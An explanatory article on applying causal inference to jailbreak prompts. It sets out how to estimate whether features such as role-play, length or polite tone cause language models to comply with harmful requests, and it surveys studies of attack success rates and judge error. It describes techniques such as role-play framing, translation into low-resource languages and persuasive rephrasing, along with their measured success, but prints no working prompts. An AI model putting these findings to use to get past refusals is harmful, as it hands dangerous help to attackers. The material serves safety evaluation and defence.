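# Estimating which features of a jailbreak prompt cause a language model to comply

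## Jailbreak prompts, refusals and the basics of causal effects

A jailbreak prompt is a prompt worded so that a safety-trained language model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Many successful ones combine several properties: they are long, cast the model as a character and give it orders. A developer who wants to fix the weakness needs to know which of these properties make the model comply and which only tend to appear alongside those that do. Counting how often a property appears in successful prompts is not enough to tell them apart. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that addresses such questions, developed around the study of medical treatments and social programmes, and researchers have since adapted it to study suspected causes that are properties of a text.

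The features of jailbreak prompts tend to occur together. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and role-play was common among them. Prompts that used more tricks also tended to be longer. The earliest large family of near-copies did little more than give the model a new persona, and averaged 426 tokens. Another family, which added claims of special privileges, false premises and a requirement to answer, averaged 934.

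Simple counts can also mislead about a single property. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students attack a model with 7 billion parameters, mostly in Italian, and labelled the resulting 1,364 dialogues by technique. Most dialogues used several techniques. Impersonation or fiction appears in 105 of the 185 successful dialogues, but also in 696 of the 1,364 attempts. Its success rate was 15.1%, against 12.0% (80 of 668) for dialogues without it. Successful dialogues were also slightly shorter than average, at 169 words against 177, which goes against the inference from the online collection that length helps. Even the three-point gap for impersonation is hard to interpret, because dialogues with and without it differ in other ways too. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack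 and Defense*, where they labelled each of 100 attack templates for 37 features, including template length and command tone.

### Refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse after its general training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it prompts paired with desired answers and adjust it until it assigns those answers a high probability. The model learns to refuse if some of these examples pair harmful prompts with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the examples of this kind is enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

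Training of this kind teaches a model to answer some prompts and refuse others, and rewording a request can change which it does. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the company's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details. The model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that hinted more strongly at a harmful purpose. Since the information requested was the same, the wording made the difference. But the prompts' wording differs in more than one way, and a single pair cannot show which difference mattered.

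For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the all-or-nothing target with training that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is, while a cautious, high-level answer can still score well. Such a model can do more than fully help or flatly refuse. An analyst can still treat compliance as a yes-or-no outcome by stating a rule for judging whether the model gave the harmful help requested. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, counts as compliance.

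### Potential outcomes

Causal inference starts with what would happen to each unit under each condition. Here, each unit is a prompt, and the treatment, meaning the feature under study, is role-play framing. Let $T=1$ for a prompt with role-play and $T=0$ for one without it. Each prompt has two potential outcomes. The first, $Y(1)$, is 1 if the model would comply with the prompt in its role-play form and 0 if it would not. The second, $Y(0)$, is defined the same way for the prompt without role-play, with all else held fixed.

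The effect of role-play on one prompt is $Y(1)-Y(0)$. It equals 1 if role-play turns a refusal into compliance, 0 if it changes nothing, and −1 if it backfires. Backfiring does occur with jailbreak prompts: Shen and colleagues describe a question about campaign emails that GPT-3.5 answered when they asked it plainly and refused when they wrapped it in a jailbreak prompt. The average treatment effect is the mean over all prompts,

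$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1)-Y(0)],$$

where $E$ stands for an average.

A data set records only one of the two outcomes for each prompt, the one for the form that somebody submitted. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats this as the central difficulty of the subject. With a language model, a researcher can observe both outcomes by submitting both forms of the prompt, but somebody must first write the missing form, and adding a character usually adds words too. There are also competing definitions of what "all else held fixed" should mean for a text.

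The notation also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the features of one prompt do not affect the model's response to another, which is plausible for separate conversations but doubtful for successive turns of the same one, where the earlier turns remain in the model's input. The second, called consistency, is that the treatment comes in only one version. Role-play comes in several. In the combined attacks that Giarrusso and colleagues labelled, 240 of the 331 uses of role-play cast the model as an alternative AI, and the rest gave it other roles. If these variants differ in their effect, the "effect of role-play" depends on how common each one is. Random assignment does not solve this problem, as Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, because it only determines which prompts receive the treatment, and the ambiguity is in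 the treatment itself.

### A thousand prompts

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 jailbreak attempts, half with role-play and half without. The table gives the model's compliance rate for each kind of prompt, using invented numbers.

| | With role-play | Without role-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 400 prompts, 60% | 100 prompts, 55% | 5 points |
| Short | 100 prompts, 30% | 400 prompts, 25% | 5 points |
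| All | 500 prompts, 54% | 500 prompts, 31% | 23 points |

In the raw figures, role-play prompts succeed 23 percentage points more often than other prompts. Among prompts of similar length, role-play raises compliance by 5 points. The other 18 points come from length. Long prompts succeed 30 points more often than short ones, with or without role-play, and 80% of role-play prompts are long, compared with 20% of the others. That difference in shares is 0.6, and 0.6 times 30 points is 18 points.

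Length is a confounder in this example because it is another property of the prompt that is correlated with role-play and also affects compliance. The raw gap of 23 combines the effects of length and role-play. The average effect of role-play over the whole collection is a weighted mean of its effects in the subgroups, and since both of those are 5, the average is also 5.

Confounding can also reverse the sign of an effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment lowers the outcome by about 0.5 on average. If a doctor can foresee each patient's response and treats only those the treatment will not harm, the treated patients do better than the untreated by 2.17. If treatment is assigned by coin flip instead, the treated patients do worse by 0.55, which is close to the true effect. People who write jailbreak prompts lack this foresight, but they try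 out variants and keep the ones that work. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had curated their prompts for more than 100 days. In a collection built up this way, a prompt may contain a feature because the feature helped there, and the prompts on which it failed may never have been posted online.

### When adjustment works

Reading the 5 points as the effect of role-play requires ignorability, which means that prompts with and without the feature are comparable once the adjusted-for properties are held fixed. If $X$ stands for those properties, the usual statement is that $T$ is independent of $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ given $X$. Here $X$ is length alone. The assumption is then that long prompts with role-play would have succeeded as often as long prompts without it if neither group had used role-play, and also if both had. The same must hold for short prompts. If role-play prompts also give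 more orders, and orders raise compliance, ignorability fails and some of the 5 points are due to the imperative tone. The table would not reveal this. Assigning role-play to each prompt by coin flip would guarantee ignorability, but without random assignment the analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of how the prompts came about.

Adjustment also requires overlap, or positivity, meaning that prompts with and without the feature both occur at every value of the variables adjusted for. The example meets this requirement because 100 long prompts don't use role-play. If every long prompt used role-play, there would be no long prompts without it to compare with the 60% in the table, and collecting more data of the same kind would not provide any.

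The propensity score puts overlap into numbers. It is the probability that a prompt has the feature, given what is adjusted for:

$$e(x) = P(T=1 \mid X=x).$$

The propensity score is 0.8 for long prompts and 0.2 for short ones, and overlap means that it is never 0 or 1. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that if adjusting for a long list of properties removes the confounding, then adjusting for the score alone removes it too.

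With these assumptions in place, the unobservable average turns into one that the analyst can compute:

$$E[Y(1)] = \sum_x P(X=x)\,E[Y(1)\mid X=x] = \sum_x P(X=x)\,E[Y\mid T=1, X=x].$$

The first equality splits the average by length. The second uses ignorability to replace all prompts of a given length with the role-play prompts of that length, consistency to replace the potential outcome with the recorded one, and overlap to guarantee that such prompts exist. Half the collection is long and half short, so if every prompt used role-play, compliance would be half of 60% plus half of 30%, or 45%. If none did, it would be half of 55% plus half of 25%, or 40%, which is again a difference of 5 points.

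### The standard estimators

A table can hold one yes-or-no confounder but not the properties of real prompts, so analysts have to fit statistical models instead. In *The Confounder Trap*, a study of text treatments, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) compared four estimators.

The difference in means is the average outcome with the feature minus the average outcome without it. In the example it is 23 points, which would be a sound estimate of role-play's effect if the prompts that used role-play had been chosen at random.

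In outcome regression, the analyst fits a model that predicts compliance from the feature and the other properties. The analyst then uses this model to predict every prompt's compliance twice, once with the feature switched on and once with it off, and averages the differences.

Inverse propensity weighting does not require a model of compliance. It gives each role-play prompt a weight of $1/e(x)$ and each other prompt a weight of $1/(1-e(x))$, so that unusual combinations count for more. A short role-play prompt counts five times and a long one 1.25 times, so the estimated compliance with role-play is (30 × 5 + 240 × 1.25) / 1,000, or 45%. The same calculation for the other prompts gives 40%. Scores near 0 or 1 are a problem because they can produce very large weights. A role-play prompt with a score of 0.01 would count a hundred times, and a few such prompts can dominate the estimate. Neubrander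 and colleagues therefore raise estimated scores below 0.1 to 0.1 and lower those above 0.9 to 0.9. This common remedy makes the estimate more stable, but the choice of cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

The doubly robust estimator combines the last two. It begins with the outcome regression and corrects it by the regression's own errors, weighted by inverse propensity:

$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\left[\sum_{\text{all}}\big(\hat m_{1i}-\hat m_{0i}\big)+\sum_{\text{role-play}}w_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat m_{1i}\big)-\sum_{\text{others}}w_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat m_{0i}\big)\right].$$

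Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $\hat m_{1i}$ and $\hat m_{0i}$ are the compliance rates predicted for prompt $i$ with and without the feature, and $w_i$ is the prompt's inverse propensity weight, computed from its estimated propensity score. *Posterior Predictive Propensity Scores and p-Values* (2022) explains that the estimate approaches the true effect as data accumulate if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. In the example, suppose the outcome model ignores length and predicts 54% for every prompt with role-play and 31% for every prompt without. With correct propensity scores, its weighted errors come to −9 points with role-play and +9 without, and adding them to the predictions gives the correct rates of 45% and 40%. If instead the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity score to 0.5, the outcome model's errors average zero within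 each group of prompts, so they still average zero after weighting. If both models leave out a confounder, neither can correct the resulting bias.

### Text as treatment, text as a source of confounders

Topic, tone and style are harder to quantify than length, so analysts often represent them with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) describes it as typical practice to use the embedding as $X$, to capture length, content and style together. Shen and colleagues computed a 384-number embedding for each of their prompts and found that most jailbreak prompts lay near ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. Many of those ordinary prompts ask the model to play a character, so an embedding of the whole text carries information about role-play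 as well as topic.

How much that matters depends on the role of the text in the causal question. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, asked whether including a theorem improves a paper's chance of acceptance at a conference. Papers on technical subjects are more likely to include theorems and may be accepted at different rates, so subject is a confounder. The data did not list subject, but it could be inferred from the abstracts. The treatment in that study is whether the paper has a theorem, and the text serves as a source of confounders. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of such work, adds cases where the wording itself is the confounder, as when the language of a social media post influences both whether a censor removes it and how much its author posts afterwards. Overlap can be fragile even when text supplies the confounders,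 because a long text may contain details that almost reveal the treatment. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) addresses this problem.

In other studies, the treatment is a property of the text. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with Black-sounding names received callbacks 6.45% of the time, and those with white-sounding names 9.65%. Because the names were randomised, the difference between these rates was enough to estimate the effect of the name on callbacks. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider a harder question, where the treatment is not randomised: whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The email's topic and writing quality may affect both its tone and the response time, and the analyst has to infer topic and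 quality from the same words that make the email polite or rude.

Jailbreak prompts pose this harder form of the problem because role-play, length, imperative tone and topic are all features of the same text, which therefore contains both the treatment and the confounders. Adjusting for too little of the text leaves confounding in place, but adjusting for all of it breaks overlap, because the full prompt determines whether it uses role-play and the propensity score is always 0 or 1.

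## What counts as the effect of one feature of a prompt

Whether an analyst should adjust for length, tone or topic depends on what "the effect of role-play" means. The effect can include or exclude the differences in these properties that accompany role-play, and it can be an average over all prompts or only some. Each choice defines a different quantity, and their values can differ greatly on the same data.

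### Natural and isolated effects

Split each prompt into the feature $T$ and everything else in the text, $X$. Write $Y(t,x)$ for the model's compliance with a prompt that has feature value $t$ and remainder $x$. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, define the natural effect as

$$\tau_{\text{nat}} = E[Y(1,X)\mid T=1]-E[Y(0,X)\mid T=0].$$

The natural effect of a feature compares prompts that have it with prompts that don't, leaving the rest of each prompt as it usually occurs. The natural effect of role-play therefore includes the effect of the extra length that tends to come with it. One argument for the natural effect is that some features are hard to separate from others. Optimism, for example, nearly always occurs with positive emotion, and it is hard to say what optimism without positive emotion would be. Neubrander and colleagues describe the same quantity as the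 effect of exposure to documents that have a feature. They note that an experimenter can estimate it by giving readers randomly chosen documents and comparing average outcomes for documents with and without the feature.

That experiment does not isolate the effect of the feature itself. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, use the term aliasing for cases where another property that affects the outcome changes along with the feature from one text to another. In their invented example, researchers randomly assign campaign advertisements to voters. Attacking an opponent lowers turnout by 8 percentage points on average. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements focus on policy, compared with two thirds of the others, and a policy focus raises turnout. Average turnout is therefore 10.7 points lower among voters who see negative advertisements, even though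 the assignment was random. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments with text treatments, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019, and judged 66% of them vulnerable to aliasing.

The isolated effect removes aliasing by giving both groups the same remainder. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define it for a chosen distribution $P^*$ of remainders:

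$$\tau_{\text{iso}}(P^*)=\sum_x P^*(x)\,E[Y(1,x)-Y(0,x)].$$

The result is the average treatment effect if $P^*$ is the distribution in the whole collection, the effect on the treated if it is the distribution among prompts that have the feature, and the effect on the untreated if it is the distribution among prompts that lack the feature.

We can see how much these quantities differ by changing one figure for the thousand invented prompts in the previous section, so that long prompts without role-play succeed 45% of the time instead of 55%. We assume that length is the only other property that affects success.

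| | With role-play | Without role-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 400 prompts, 60% | 100 prompts, 45% | 15 points |
| Short | 100 prompts, 30% | 400 prompts, 25% | 5 points |
| All | 500 prompts, 54% | 500 prompts, 29% | 25 points |

The natural effect is the raw gap of 25 points. The isolated effects are weighted averages of 15 and 5:

| Quantity | Share of long prompts | Value |
|---|---|---|
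| Average effect, all prompts | 50% | 10 points |
| Effect on prompts with role-play | 80% | 13 points |
| Effect on prompts without role-play | 20% | 7 points |

The effect on the treated is the relevant one for explaining past attacks. If the 500 role-play prompts had kept their length but lost the role-play, 65 fewer would have succeeded, or 13% of the 500. The effect on the untreated is useful for predicting future attacks. If the other 500 writers added role-play and changed nothing else, 35 more prompts would succeed. The natural effect is 12 percentage points larger than the effect on the treated because the two groups' prompts also differ in length.

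Estimating the effect on the treated also requires less of the data than estimating the average effect over all prompts. For the effect on the treated, every kind of remainder found among role-play prompts must also occur without role-play. The average effect additionally requires every kind of remainder found without role-play to occur with it.

### Carrying an effect to other prompts

An evaluator who wants to forecast misuse usually needs the natural effect, since future attackers will not hold length constant. But the natural effect depends on the collection of prompts. If only half of the role-play prompts on a new service are long, role-play prompts there will succeed 45% of the time instead of 54%, and the natural effect will fall from 25 points to 16 even though the model has not changed.

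Text-Transport, the method that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes this correction for whole texts. It takes responses from an old collection and reweights them to resemble a new one:

$$\hat\mu(P^{\text{new}})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P^{\text{new}}(W_i)}{P^{\text{old}}(W_i)}\,Y_i,$$

where $W_i$ is the full text of item $i$. The analyst does this separately for texts with and without the feature and subtracts. In the example, each long role-play prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each short one a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, which brings average compliance to 45%.

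Nobody knows the probability of a whole text, so the ratio has to be estimated with a model. One option is to train a classifier to tell which collection a text came from. If the collections are the same size, a text that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being from the new one gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The other option is to use a language model to estimate how probable the text is given a description of each collection.

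Lin and colleagues tested both versions on comments that people had rated as hateful or not, using Reddit as the old collection and the social network Gab as the new one. On Reddit, internet slang, expressions of insight and mentions of family had no significant effect on the ratings. After transport to Gab, each made a comment significantly less likely to be rated hateful, in line with effects estimated directly from Gab's ratings. The classifier version's error in the average rating was 0.257 standard deviations of the rating, compared with 0.351 for a simple baseline. The language-model version's error was 0.943, because a few very large weights made it unstable.

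The main limit for jailbreak prompts is that reweighting cannot add kinds of text that the old collection lacks. Lin and colleagues require that any text that could occur in the new population could also have occurred in the old one, and they doubt that effects would carry over from technical manuals to Shakespearean poetry. A new family of attacks may differ as much from last year's prompts. Reweighting also changes only the mix of texts, so it doesn't estimate the effect on a different model. An evaluator who already has the new prompts can often submit them directly, so transport is most useful when judging responses is expensive or the model is no longer available.

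### Length as confounder or as part of role-play

Role-play may be the reason a prompt is long, since setting a scene takes words. Adjusting for length instead treats length as separate from role-play. The table above is compatible with either account.

Suppose the people who wrote the 400 long role-play prompts would have written long prompts in any case. Length is then a confounder, and removing role-play lowers compliance among the 500 role-play prompts by 13 points. Now suppose instead that 300 of the 400 are long only because of the scene-setting. Without role-play they would be short and would succeed 25% of the time, 35 points less often than they do now. The average drop is

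$$\frac{300\times35+100\times15+100\times5}{500}=25\text{ points}.$$

The compliance rates are identical in the two cases, so we can tell them apart only by knowing how people write such prompts. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for properties that the treatment causes. For instance, they regard the tone of a negative advertisement as part of what makes it negative.

Gui and Veitch handle the problem by dividing a text into three parts. One depends only on the feature, such as a sentence that gives the model a character. Another depends on both the feature and the writer's other aims, such as a plot built around a particular topic. The last depends only on the other aims. If $X_{TZ}$ stands for the mixed part and $X_Z$ for the last, their controlled direct effect is

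$$\text{CDE}=E\big[Y(1,X_{TZ},X_Z)-Y(0,X_{TZ},X_Z)\mid T=1\big].$$

The controlled direct effect averages over prompts that have the feature and leaves the mixed part of each prompt unchanged. If scene-setting belongs to the mixed part, this effect is 13 points in the example under both accounts, because it excludes any effect role-play has by lengthening the prompt. It has the same form as the isolated effect on the treated, with the mixed part counted in the remainder. An analyst who counts the plot as part of role-play estimates a different effect.

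The controlled direct effect is useful to a developer deciding what to train against. If most of the 25 points come from length, teaching the model to recognise invented characters will leave long prompts without them as successful as before. Someone explaining why a particular attack worked would more naturally ask what would have happened if the writer had not used role-play at all, and the answer includes the effect of the length that role-play added.

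Even the narrower quantity is harder to isolate than the formula suggests. Removing a hundred-word scene from a prompt also shortens the prompt by a hundred words, unless other text replaces it, and that text has content of its own. The analyst can't hold both length and all other content fixed, so they have to choose which matters more.

### Features that change what is requested

Two prompts on the same topic can ask for very different things. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took 265 requests for usable harmful content and rewrote each to ask for something harmless on the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts. An analyst who matched prompts by topic alone could mistake the effect of a different request for an effect of framing.

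Some features inherently change the request. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 requests to commit research misconduct were rewritten as questions about whether the act is acceptable. Average refusal across eight models rose from 52% to 88%. The models still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests in the study as misconduct, so the rewriting had kept the subject and its wrongness. But asking whether an act is acceptable is a different request from instructing a model to do it, and "compliance" means something different for each. The 36-point rise is therefore a sound estimate of what happens when people ask instead of instruct, but not of how a question form affects a model's willingness to give the same help.

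Adding role-play to a prompt can change what counts as complying with it. If the prompt asks for a story in which a character follows a set of instructions, rather than for the instructions themselves, the model may satisfy it with a vague story that helps nobody. One solution is to have the judge decide whether the response contains a specified kind of harmful help, whatever the prompt asked for, so that a vague story counts as non-compliance. This suits developers and forecasters, who care about the harmful help a model actually gives. However, the effect of role-play then includes any change in how useful the answers are, so role-play might lower compliance simply by leading the model to write less useful ones. Researchers who want to know whether role-play weakens refusal itself would have to compare only prompts that ask for the same help.

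### Polite tone and other treatments with many versions

A writer can be polite by thanking the model, greeting it or apologising for the trouble. Consistency requires these wordings to be interchangeable, a condition that *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) calls treatment-variation irrelevance. This condition is doubtful in many medical cases. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. A mother who starts may continue for weeks or months, with or without supplementing, and the effect on her infant's weight may differ in each case.

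Suppose that thanking raises compliance by 2 points, greeting by 3 and apologising by 10. In a collection where 80% of polite prompts apologise and the rest give thanks, the effect of politeness is 8.4 points. With the shares reversed it is 3.6. Neither figure is wrong, since each is the effect of politeness as it occurs in that collection. If $K^1$ is the version a prompt would have when polite, and $K^0$ its version otherwise, the quantity is

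$$E[Y(1,K^1)]-E[Y(0,K^0)].$$

*Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine* (2020) explains that estimating this average requires less than estimating the effect of one version. To estimate the average, polite prompts must be comparable to other prompts after adjustment. To estimate the effect of apologising, the analyst must also account for why some polite writers apologise and others give thanks.

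Scoring politeness by degree creates a further problem. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a treatment adds up several components, the effect of one more unit can put negative weights on some component effects, even when researchers assign the treatment at random. In the numbers above, a prompt that only apologises has one marker of politeness and gains 10 points, while a prompt with a greeting and thanks has two markers and, if the effects add up, gains 5. Every marker increases compliance, but moving from the first prompt to the second raises the politeness score by one and lowers compliance by 5 points, because it also removes the apology. In the paper's study of how enrichment activities affect children's skills, some estimates placed at least 30 to 40% of their weight on comparisons of this kind, and excluding them roughly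 doubled the size of the estimated effect.

The average effect over current wordings is enough for forecasting as long as the mix of wordings stays stable, which is doubtful when attackers copy whatever works. Separate effects for each wording are more useful to a developer, because the average can be 3.6 points even when one wording adds 10. An explanation of a single attack concerns only the effect of the wording used in that attack.

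### Intended, labelled and processed features

So far we have treated $T$ as a fact about the prompt, but it could refer to what the writer meant, what an annotator recorded or how the model interpreted the words. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card et al., 2020) defines a separate effect for each of the corresponding stages in human communication. The writer's effect is the change in outcome from telling people to write politely. The reader's effect is the change in outcome from changing whether the reader perceives politeness. A third quantity replaces the reader's perception with the output of a classifier or word list.

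The writer's and reader's effects are the same if readers always perceive what writers intend and the usual conditions on confounding and overlap hold. But readers may misunderstand writers. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (2020) compares what people meant by their comments in online discussions with what others took them to mean. Models predicted intentions less well when trained on readers' perceptions than when trained on writers' own reports. Fong and Grimmer avoid this problem by defining the feature as a function of the text alone because, they argue, an intention can affect a reader only through the words. The same is true of a language model, which receives only the text.

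For jailbreak prompts, it still matters whether a feature is defined by what the writer intended or by how the prompt is labelled. Advice or warnings to users would influence what writers intend. A filter that blocks prompts labelled as role-play relies on the label, so its benefit depends on the label's errors as well as on the feature's effect. A developer can't tell from either the intent or the label whether the model treats a given prompt as fiction.

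Studying how role-play affects the model internally requires a different intervention from editing the prompt. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) keeps the prompt the same and alters the model's internal state just before it begins to answer. It computes a correction from the difference in that state between plain and role-play versions of requests, applies the correction to harmful role-play prompts and checks whether refusals increase. If they do, the altered state is part of the reason role-play works. The size of the increase is not the effect of deleting role-play from the prompt, because there may be no edit to the words that would produce exactly the same internal change. Such results help explain an attack's mechanism and may suggest a repair, but they can't replace an estimate of how often rewording changes the answer.

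### Features that may be impossible to separate

The isolated effect requires prompts that differ only in the feature. For some features, such prompts arguably could not exist. For example, a text cannot cast the model as a character without mentioning or implying one. If the remainder $x$ includes "mentions a character for the model to play", then $P(T=1\mid X=x)$ is 0 or 1 for every $x$, and either $Y(1,x)$ or $Y(0,x)$ refers to a prompt that nobody could write.

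Fong and Grimmer make a related point using an artificial property that matches the feature except that its value is flipped for 20% of the texts with the feature and 20% of those without it. This property is correlated with the feature and appears to affect the outcome, so it looks like a confounder, and no study could rule out the endless properties like it. "All else held fixed" therefore has to refer to a limited set of conceptually distinct properties. If one of these affects the outcome and can occur only alongside the feature, they say the analyst can either measure it and adjust for it or make it part of the treatment. When the property and the feature are linked by meaning, as characters and role-play are, only the second option seems workable.

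Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem with obesity. Hernán and Taubman held that its effect on mortality is ill defined because losing weight through exercise may affect survival differently from losing it through liposuction. In their view, a meaningful causal claim must specify the intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this rule would stop researchers from treating obesity, high blood pressure or a gene variant as a cause, which epidemiologists have done successfully in the past. The paper's *Authors' Reply* to critics adds that Judea Pearl and James Woodward also define causes through interventions, but accept any logically possible change in a variable and would have no difficulty in principle with the effect of obesity.

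Role-play in a collected prompt resembles obesity in this respect, since the record does not show what the prompt would have been without it. But an analyst can state a precise edit. Let $r$ be a rule for changing a text, such as deleting every sentence that assigns the model a character. Its effect on role-play prompts is

$$\tau_r=E[Y(W)-Y(r(W))\mid T=1].$$

Here $W$ is the original prompt, and both terms are well defined even if role-play cannot be separated from the mention of a character. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) takes this approach, using a language model to edit the text, for example to make it angrier while preserving its other properties. The paper cautions that biases in the generated text may keep the edit from changing only the intended property.

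$\tau_r$ supports a narrower claim than the general statement that role-play makes models comply. Deleting sentences shortens a prompt and may leave the rest incoherent, and $\tau_r$ includes the consequences of both. It also depends on the prompts chosen. Fong and Grimmer show that an effect measured on a single text extends to others only if the feature does not interact with the rest of the text. The narrower claim may be enough for a developer testing a specific defence. The general statement would need similar results from several different edits, applied to many prompts. If the edits give different results, "the effect of role-play" has no single value, and the analyst should report the effect of each edit separately.

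## Measuring the feature and the model's compliance

The formulas so far treat compliance and the feature as known for every prompt. In a real data set, a judge decides whether the model complied, and an annotator or classifier decides whether the prompt uses role-play. Both make mistakes, which can shrink the estimated effect, enlarge it or produce one where no real effect exists.

### Non-refusal and harmful help

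The simplest judges search a response for stock refusal phrases and count the jailbreak as successful if they find none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this keyword matching with two other methods. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into languages with little training data and translates the responses back into English. Others set the request in a fictional scenario or rephrase it persuasively.

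Besides keyword matching, the team used a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and the language model Qwen3-30B with scoring instructions from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. Under those instructions, a refusal or a response with no specific help scores zero. Qwen3-30B rates any other response from 1 to 5 for specificity ($s$) and convincingness ($c$), and the score is $(s+c-2)/8$. A response succeeds only if it scores above 0.5, so one rated 3 on both scales fails.

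| Share of 150 request–model pairs counted as successes | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating the request raises the success rate by 83 points over the unchanged request under keyword matching but lowers it by 5 points under Qwen3-30B, even though the translated version had four attempts and the unchanged one had only one. The team read 50 of Vicuna's responses to the translation attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

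The judges differ in more than strictness, since the classifier counts many more successes than Qwen3-30B does for translation but none for the fictional scenario. Qwen3-30B's figures are not ground truth either, because nobody has checked its labels in this study against independent hand labels, and the same model wrote the persuasive prompts.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, separates refusal from help by sorting responses into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Eight language models applied these categories to the same 900 responses. The share they did not label as refusals ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, while the share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Changing the judging rule to count responses that explain how to prevent the harm as evasion instead of refusal raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. Two further revisions brought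 the total increase to 16.3 points, but the same judge's compliance rate hardly changed.

A model may also state a refusal and then provide the requested content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore label each response by the content it provides, and include a category for partial compliance. Their judge model agreed with hand labels on 95 of 100 responses. Across 16 models, 17% of responses complied fully and 4% partially, so counting partial compliance raises the compliance rate from 17% to 21%.

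### How judge error changes the effect

Let $\alpha$ be the true compliance rate in a group of prompts. The judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of compliant responses that it labels compliant. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of non-compliant responses that it labels non-compliant, and its false-positive rate is $1-Sp$. On average, the judge reports a compliance rate of

$$Se\,\alpha+(1-Sp)(1-\alpha)=(1-Sp)+(Se+Sp-1)\,\alpha.$$

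If the error rates are the same with and without the feature, the term $1-Sp$ cancels when the analyst subtracts one group from the other:

$$\text{observed effect}=(Se+Sp-1)\,(\alpha_1-\alpha_0).$$

The multiplier, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Equal error rates therefore shrink an effect but cannot reverse it, unless the judge does worse than guessing. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones, so its $J$ is 0.836 + 0.621 − 1, or about 0.46, and a true effect of 10 points would appear as 4.6. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference, on the reasoning that this absorbs part of the error common to both, but the algebra supports that reasoning only to the extent that they share the error.

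Now suppose that true compliance is 20% with and without role-play, and that the judge's sensitivity is 80% in both groups, but that its false-positive rate is 5% without role-play and 15% with it. The judge reports 16% + 4% = 20% compliance without role-play and 16% + 12% = 28% with it. An effect of 8 points has appeared from nothing. Writing $F$ for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

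$$\text{observed effect}=J_0(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)+(Se_1-Se_0)\,\alpha_1+(F_1-F_0)(1-\alpha_1).$$

When compliance is rare, a change in the false-positive rate distorts the measured compliance rate more than an equal change in sensitivity. In the example, sensitivity would have to fall by 40 points on role-play prompts to offset a 10-point rise in the false-positive rate.

A judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge mostly misses successes on the first system and mostly raises false alarms on the second. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. A study of role-play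 likewise needs to report the judge's errors separately for prompts with and without role-play.

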